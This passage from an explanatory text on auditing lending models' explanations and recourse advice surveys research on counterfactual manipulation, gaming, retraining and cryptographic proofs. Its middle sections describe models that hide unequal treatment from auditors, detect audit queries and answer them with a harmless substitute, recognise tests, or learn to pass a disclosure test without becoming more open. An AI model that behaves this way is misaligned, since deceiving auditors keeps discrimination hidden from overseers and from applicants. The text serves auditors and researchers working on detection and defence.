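*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem that a recourse test would not expose, because the advice works for everybody. The weakness is in a common method of searching for counterfactuals, which starts from the applicant's file and makes small improvements until no further small change helps. Two nearly identical starting points can lead to different results, so the program may recommend a large change when a much smaller one would work.

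Slack and colleagues trained neural networks to hide unequal recourse from auditors. When an auditor searched people's real files for the changes that would reverse a decision, two groups seemed to need changes of similar size. But after a slight alteration to the favoured group's files, the search found that much smaller changes would work for them. In one illustration, the alteration changed a man's age by half a year.

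The experiments used the German Credit dataset, with women as the disadvantaged group, and a dataset on violent crime in US communities, with majority-Black communities as the disadvantaged group. The table shows the average size of the recommended change for two search methods. Sizes are only comparable within a row.

| | Disadvantaged group | Favoured group | Favoured group, altered files |
|---|---|---|---|
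| Crime, Wachter and colleagues' method | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
| Crime, DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 |
| German Credit, DiCE | 6.3 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

In the first row, the hidden route was 20 times easier than the one the auditor saw. On German Credit, hidden routes were only about twice as easy, probably because the search could change just seven features, compared with 99 in the crime data. The manipulated models were about as accurate as ordinary ones, so an auditor could not detect them by looking for poor predictions.

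Slack and colleagues also tested defences on the crime data. Adding random noise to the file before the search cut the 20-fold advantage to 1.2-fold, but the model's accuracy fell from 81% to 75%. Smaller models were also harder to manipulate but less accurate. The demonstration assumes that the provider knows which search method the auditor will use. For a model with few possible inputs, an auditor could avoid the problem by listing every case the person could reach, as Kothari and colleagues do, instead of using a search that may stop too early.

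### Training language models to disclose influences

In the demonstrations so far, a separate program produced the explanation. A language model can also write a misleading account of its own decision, and experiments with hints have shown that its reasoning often omits what influenced the answer. Developers can try to correct this through training, but the model may learn to pass the test used in training without becoming more open in general.

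Cheah and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They rewarded two small models for mentioning an insertion when it had changed the decision and for not mentioning it when it hadn't. The insertions were random words or biased suggestions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Half of them had changed the decision, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would be rewarded only half the time.

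After training on inserted random words, the correlation between influence and mention was 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The gains held up on new sets of questions but carried over much less to the other kind of insertion. After the same training, Llama scored only 0.18 on biased suggestions. Training on biased suggestions did not help Llama with random words, and Qwen's training did not carry over in either direction.

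Cheah and colleagues looked for signs that the models were cheating. The explanations did not copy more of the question, but they became shorter, especially when the model treated the insertion as irrelevant. A larger concern is that the researchers used the models' decisions before training to determine which insertions mattered, and did not measure how much training changed those decisions. Some of the gain may therefore not reflect better disclosure.

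This suggests that a lender's model trained to disclose the influence of an applicant's postcode might still omit the influence of a branch manager's note. An auditor would need to test kinds of influence that the developer had not used in training.

### Safeguards and their limits

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that current models often recognise tests. A system that can tell an audit from a real application can behave well only during the audit. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a demonstration of this with a conventional model. The explanation methods SHAP and LIME query a model with artificial cases, which often look unlike real applicants. The system detected those queries and answered them with a harmless substitute model, so its explanations looked fair while the real model discriminated.

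Recourse tests share this weakness if the edited file looks unrealistic. Unannounced tests are harder to spot, particularly if the tester uses realistic files and the ordinary application form. But lenders check identities and credit records, so a tester can't easily invent a borrower. Keeping tests secret also makes it harder for providers to know what compliance requires. Slack and colleagues note that regulators often publish their tests to make this clear, which helps a dishonest provider prepare. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes fairness auditing as an arms race between faking compliance and detecting it.

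Better measures of explanation quality may help auditors. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack on SHAP and LIME and found that one measure, AXE, always scored the correct explanations above the misleading ones, without being given the true reason. But this attack was already known, and a provider could design a new one to evade AXE.

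Comparing applicants does not depend on the explanations, so it still works when a letter is convincing. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh suggest combining counterfactuals from many people to find the features that matter throughout a model. In the car-loan example, the lender's refusals would show that everyone who failed the debt rule with debts between 40% and 55% of income was a woman.

But someone has to collect the cases, protect people's privacy and check that the reports are honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) found that a single dishonest participant in a shared audit can make a language model look fair. Each false report looks like an honest one from someone who asked unusual questions. However, the dishonest participant has to keep adjusting the reports to cancel out everyone else's, and the proposed defence looks for that pattern over time.

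Providers can also switch models between the decision and the explanation, or after an audit. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prevent this. A lender first publishes a commitment, a string that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. Each explanation then comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the applicant check, without seeing the weights, that the lender calculated the explanation correctly from the committed model. This would stop a lender from inventing a new rule for each applicant, as in Le Merrer and Trédan's attack.

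Yadav and colleagues tested the method with LIME explanations of small neural networks and random forests. For the neural networks, producing a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. A version of LIME that first searches for the nearest case with a different decision took almost five minutes. These networks had only two layers of 16 units, so proofs for a large language model would take far longer.

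A proof shows that the lender ran the agreed method on the agreed model, but it does not make the method informative. In Cheon and colleagues' experiment, changing the features that LIME picked out could seldom reverse a refusal, and proving the calculations correct would not have changed that. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could also commit to a model it had trained both to discriminate and to produce innocent-looking explanations.

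A lender that committed to a model could still choose the counterfactual that suits it. Hinns and colleagues point out that a provider can look at all the counterfactuals first and then announce whichever selection rule favours the one it wants. To prevent this, the lender would also have to commit to the selection rule in advance, and the rule would have to leave few ties between counterfactuals.

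Free-text reasons are even harder to check than LIME's, because LIME follows a fixed calculation, while a language model can write any reason. A proof could show that the same model refused the car loan and wrote the letter, but not that the letter describes why it refused.

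## What happens when applicants adapt or the model is retrained

An applicant who knows what a system counts can change the recorded fact without changing what it was meant to indicate. If months pass before the applicant reapplies, the lender may also have updated its model. Either can affect how much we can learn about the first decision from the second.

### Gaming and improvement

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to predict which applicants will succeed. But if parents found out, they could buy books that nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, call this gaming, which means using methods that are within the rules but give an unintended advantage.

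They describe it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a decision rule f. The Contestant sees the rule and can change their facts from x to y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so the Contestant makes a change only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. The Jury wants its decisions to be right about the original facts.

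The Jury's best choice may be a stricter rule. Suppose the school wants families with at least 100 books, and any family would buy up to 60 more to win a place. If the school requires 160, only the families it wants will have enough. Its decisions are as accurate as if nobody had gamed the rule, but a family with 100 books has to buy 60 it doesn't want. The school could keep its rule secret instead, but Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from decisions.

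This model treats every change as gaming because it assumes that changing the features doesn't change the true outcome. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) identifies this as a key assumption of the field. But some children might read the new books, which could change their outcomes.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, consider a company that favours programmers who contribute code to public projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who respond by contributing more will improve. If good programmers simply tend to contribute more, the extra code won't make anyone better. Miller and colleagues measure the improvement that a rule f encourages as

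I(f) = average true outcome after people respond to f − average true outcome before.

They say that a rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive, and gaming otherwise.

"Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise" proves that anyone who could reliably design rules that encourage improvement could also work out which features cause the outcome. As a simplified example, suppose applicants can change only one feature. A rule can encourage improvement only if that feature affects the outcome, so the designer's success or failure shows whether the feature is a cause. Telling gaming from improvement therefore takes causal knowledge, which a lender can't get from its records of past customers alone.

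A rule can encourage improvement even if it uses features that don't cause the outcome, so checking whether it uses only causes isn't enough to tell whether it does. For example, a high score on a coding test doesn't make anyone a better programmer, but a rule based on the score encourages people to learn to program if that is the easiest way to raise their score.

### An unused credit card

*Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) gives a lending example. Two people have the same income and are about equally likely to repay a loan, but their credit scores differ because they use different shares of their available credit.

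Suppose a lender refuses anyone using more than half of their available credit. An applicant owes $3,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit, and the refusal letter says they are using too much of their credit. The table shows two ways to respond, with invented figures for the risk of default.

| | Amount owed | Credit limit | Share in use | Decision | Risk of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | $3,000 | $5,000 | 60% | Refuse | 12% |
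| Opens a second card and never uses it | $3,000 | $10,000 | 30% | Approve | 12% |
| Pays off half the debt | $1,500 | $5,000 | 30% | Approve | 8% |

The second card is bad for the lender, which has approved someone exactly as risky as the person it refused. But under the recourse test it still supports the lender's stated reason, because the decision changed when the stated fact changed. It may even be better evidence than paying off debt, because someone who pays off $1,500 also lowers their monthly payments and perhaps their savings, and either could affect the new decision.

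The new card also changes the number of open accounts. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) mentions the number of open bank accounts as a feature of US credit scores that people can game. A tester could rule out a similar effect by having the bank raise the limit on the existing card instead.

### Advice that improves the true outcome

A lender would rather give advice that lowers the risk of default. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, propose a method that recommends only changes likely to improve the true outcome. They imagine a hospital that turns visitors away if a model predicts they have Covid. The easiest way to change the prediction may be to take cough drops, which hide a symptom but leave the visitor infected. Their method would recommend vaccination instead.

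For a person with facts x, it looks for the action a that solves

minimise cost(a; x), subject to P(good outcome | x, do(a)) ≥ γ,

where do(a) means that the person carries out the action and γ is the required probability of success. Ustun and colleagues' version required the model to approve the changed case, but this one doesn't mention the model's decision. Approval follows only if the model can recognise the improvement. If it predicts accurately after the change and approves anyone whose probability of a good outcome is above t, the chance of approval is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, that is 90%.

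Improvement-focused advice can take much more effort to follow. In a simulation of hiring programmers, the advice from standard methods was to improve one's profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model then accepted all the applicants it had rejected, but almost none had become skilled enough for the job. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience. At its strictest setting, 98% of the people who followed the advice became skilled and the model accepted 98%, but the average effort score was 11.23, compared with 0.11 for a standard method. This hundredfold difference depends on the researchers' scale, which counts one more level of education as equal to 50,000 updates to a GitHub profile. In a simulation of Covid screening, improvement-focused advice took less than four times as much effort as standard advice.

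The method also requires knowledge of what causes the outcome, which lenders rarely have. And it isn't designed to explain the original decision. If the hiring model relied mainly on GitHub activity, the method would still recommend a degree and wouldn't mention GitHub. König and colleagues therefore suggest giving separate explanations to people who want to contest a decision.

### When many people follow the same advice

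A trick that works for one applicant may stop working when thousands use it, because companies refit their models to recent data. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema et al., 2025) studies advice that stops working for this reason. It defines advice as performatively valid if the refitted model also accepts every applicant whom the original model would have accepted after they followed it. This must hold whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed the advice.

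They assume that each model is the best possible for its data, that the threshold stays the same and that no hidden factor affects several of the variables at once. Advice can then become invalid in only two ways. Both involve features that are affected by the outcome but don't cause it, as GitHub activity may reflect skill.

The advice may tell people to change an effect of what the model predicts. If many rejected programmers use software that automatically adds updates to their profiles, activity will no longer indicate skill, and the refitted model may no longer use it. The 2022 paper gives a Covid example. Half of a hospital's visitors are vaccinated, and the original model admits anyone without symptoms. Rejected visitors then take cough drops, and the hospital refits the model to equal numbers of records from before and after they did so. The new model turns away everyone who is unvaccinated,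 with or without symptoms, so the cough drops help only people who are already vaccinated.

Even advice to change a real cause can fail if the original decision, or the choice of advice, depended on an effect of the outcome. In an example from the 2025 paper, a company accepts anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified. It accepts applicants with degrees, 55% of whom are qualified, and applicants without degrees who are active on GitHub, all of whom are qualified. It rejects people with neither, who tend to be less able to work independently. If they all get degrees, only about 18% become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, the share of degree-holders who are qualified drops to about 43%, and the refitted model rejects every applicant with a degree, even though the advice was sound for the original model and everyone followed it honestly.

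Advice to change only causes stays valid if either of two further conditions holds. The first is that the hidden influences on the outcome and its effects are new each time, as when the weather affects a patient's mood on the day of an assessment. The second is that these influences persist, but the recorded facts reveal their combined effect equally well before and after the change. The second condition holds in many simple models, such as those that just add hidden influences to the known causes.

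The experiments used five kinds of simulated data and a dataset of college grades. A third of the data used for refitting came from people who had followed the advice. On the college data, refitting reduced acceptance by nearly 80% for people who had followed standard advice. Improvement-focused advice worked as well as before in every setting. The researchers designed the experiments so that effects were easier to change than causes, so the results show that standard advice can fail badly but don't indicate how often this happens.

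Even when the model stays the same, an applicant can also be rejected because other applicants improved. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) considers people competing for limited places. If many of them raise their scores, the score needed for acceptance goes up, and advice based on the old threshold may fail. A tester who can see the scores, not just the decisions, could still confirm that changing the stated fact raised the applicant's score.

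### When recourse makes decisions less accurate

*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) shows that recourse can increase a lender's mistakes even when applicants genuinely improve. A good model's predictions are least certain for people at the approval threshold, which is exactly where the smallest successful change puts an applicant.

Suppose a lender refuses 100 people, 10 of whom would have repaid, so it makes 10 mistakes. All 100 then make the smallest change that wins approval, which raises each person's chance of repaying to 50%. The lender approves them all and makes about 50 mistakes, because about half of them default. If the changes only game the model, without making anyone more likely to repay, 90 default and the lender makes 90 mistakes.

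Fokkema and colleagues prove that this kind of recourse makes the best possible model less accurate whenever anyone the model refused takes it up. In one simulated example, the error rate rose from roughly 10% to 31% with genuine changes, and would have been 50% with gaming. In experiments on real census and home-equity data, errors also increased for most models. On the census data, when people followed counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method, the error rate of a simple logistic model rose from 21% to 30%, but the error rate of a model made of many decision trees fell from 15% to 5%. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that the exceptions may be models that were already inaccurate for the people they refused. They had to simulate the outcomes, because nobody knows whether the people in the data would have changed if they had followed the advice.

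Accuracy isn't all that matters, however. In the example of 100 refused borrowers, genuine recourse raises the number who would repay from 10 to 50. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions might differ if borrowers and lenders weighed mistakes differently. Advice that takes people well past the threshold could avoid the problem, as improvement-focused recourse does when γ is high.

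A lender that expects applicants to follow its advice might raise its threshold in advance, like the school that asks for 160 books. If applicants meet the criteria without becoming less risky, the higher threshold restores the original accuracy but wastes everyone's effort. If they do become less risky, the same people get loans as before, but some have to reduce their risk first.

### Retraining and equally accurate models

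Advice can also stop working when nobody has gamed the model and the data have hardly changed. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021), Black, Fredrikson and colleagues trained a neural network, generated counterfactuals for it, and tested them on 100 retrained versions. Each version differed from the original only in missing one training record or starting from different random values. The table shows how often counterfactuals failed on three credit datasets, first for a version of Wachter and colleagues' method and then after an adjustment called Stable Neighbor Search.

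| | Standard: one record removed | Standard: new starting values | Adjusted: one record removed | Adjusted: new starting values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 41% | 56% | 0% | 7% |
| Home-equity loans | 30% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30% | 78% | 0% | 4% |

On a dataset about seizures, another standard method failed 94% of the time. These methods look for small changes, so their counterfactuals often end close to the threshold, where a slight shift in it can invalidate them. A recourse test that cuts debt payments from $1,500 to $900 might fail less often, but the experiment didn't include such changes.

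Making a larger change doesn't reliably solve the problem, because a neural network can have several boundaries between approval and refusal, and moving away from one may bring the applicant closer to another. A counterfactual's distance from the original case explained at most 17% of the variation in failure rates. Stable Neighbor Search instead looks for places where the model is confident and its output changes slowly. Its counterfactuals were still about two to seven times as far from the original cases as standard counterfactuals were.

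Advice that still works after a model is retrained can be unfair as well as demanding. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) ran 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets for *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*. Advice that was more reliable after retraining tended to direct people towards regions of the data where favourable outcomes were common, and these regions often reflect how the majority lives. This made the advice harder to follow, and the added difficulty was greatest for minority groups. Some methods kept making the advice more demanding even when this no longer made it more reliable.

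Ganesh and colleagues propose that the lender share the burden by training several equally accurate models and deploying the one under which the most earlier advice still works. If one person's advice has an independent probability p of working under each model, the chance that it works under at least one of k models is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.5 and three models, that is 87.5%. But the lender has to use the same model for everyone, so some people's advice may still fail. In the experiments, choosing the best of 10 models made advice more reliable and choosing from 100 helped further, especially when about half the advice would otherwise have failed.

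Advice that works for every model a lender might choose is harder to find. Jabbari (2026) found in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* that requiring approval from more varied models could greatly reduce the success rate for a given amount of effort. Sometimes no set of facts satisfies them all. Equally accurate models can also reach the same decision for different reasons, as *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out. A letter that correctly explains why one model refused an applicant could therefore be wrong about the model that replaces it.

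### Testing the original version

If an applicant makes the changes named in a refusal letter and is refused again months later, the letter may still have described the earlier model correctly, because the lender may have retrained it since. An approval doesn't confirm the letter either, since the new model might have approved the original application. To test whether a stated reason was faithful, the tester should make the named changes to the original file and submit it to the model version that made the decision. Running the same file through the current model helps explain what happened to the applicant.

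| Original model, corrected file | Current model, corrected file | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | The reason passes, and the advice still works. |
| Approve | Refuse | The reason passes, but the advice has expired. |
| Refuse | Approve | The reason fails, and the later approval doesn't rescue it. |
| Refuse | Refuse | The reason fails, and retraining can't be the explanation. |

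A failure in the last two rows could still mean that the change was too small or that there was another sufficient reason. The original file matters as well as the original model. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that a reapplication is a new decision about the same person, whose hidden circumstances may have changed.

The lender would have to keep the old model, its threshold and the program that prepared the data. For a language model, it would also have to keep the exact prompt and settings. A lender that rents its model from another company could lose the old version when that company retires it. The cryptographic commitments described in the previous section could show that the preserved weights are the ones the lender used.

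Preserving the old model doesn't help an applicant whose advice has expired. König and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that recourse should either stay valid indefinitely or come with a clear expiry date. But if a lender promises to honour advice that applicants can follow by gaming the model, it commits to approving some borrowers it knows are still likely to default.
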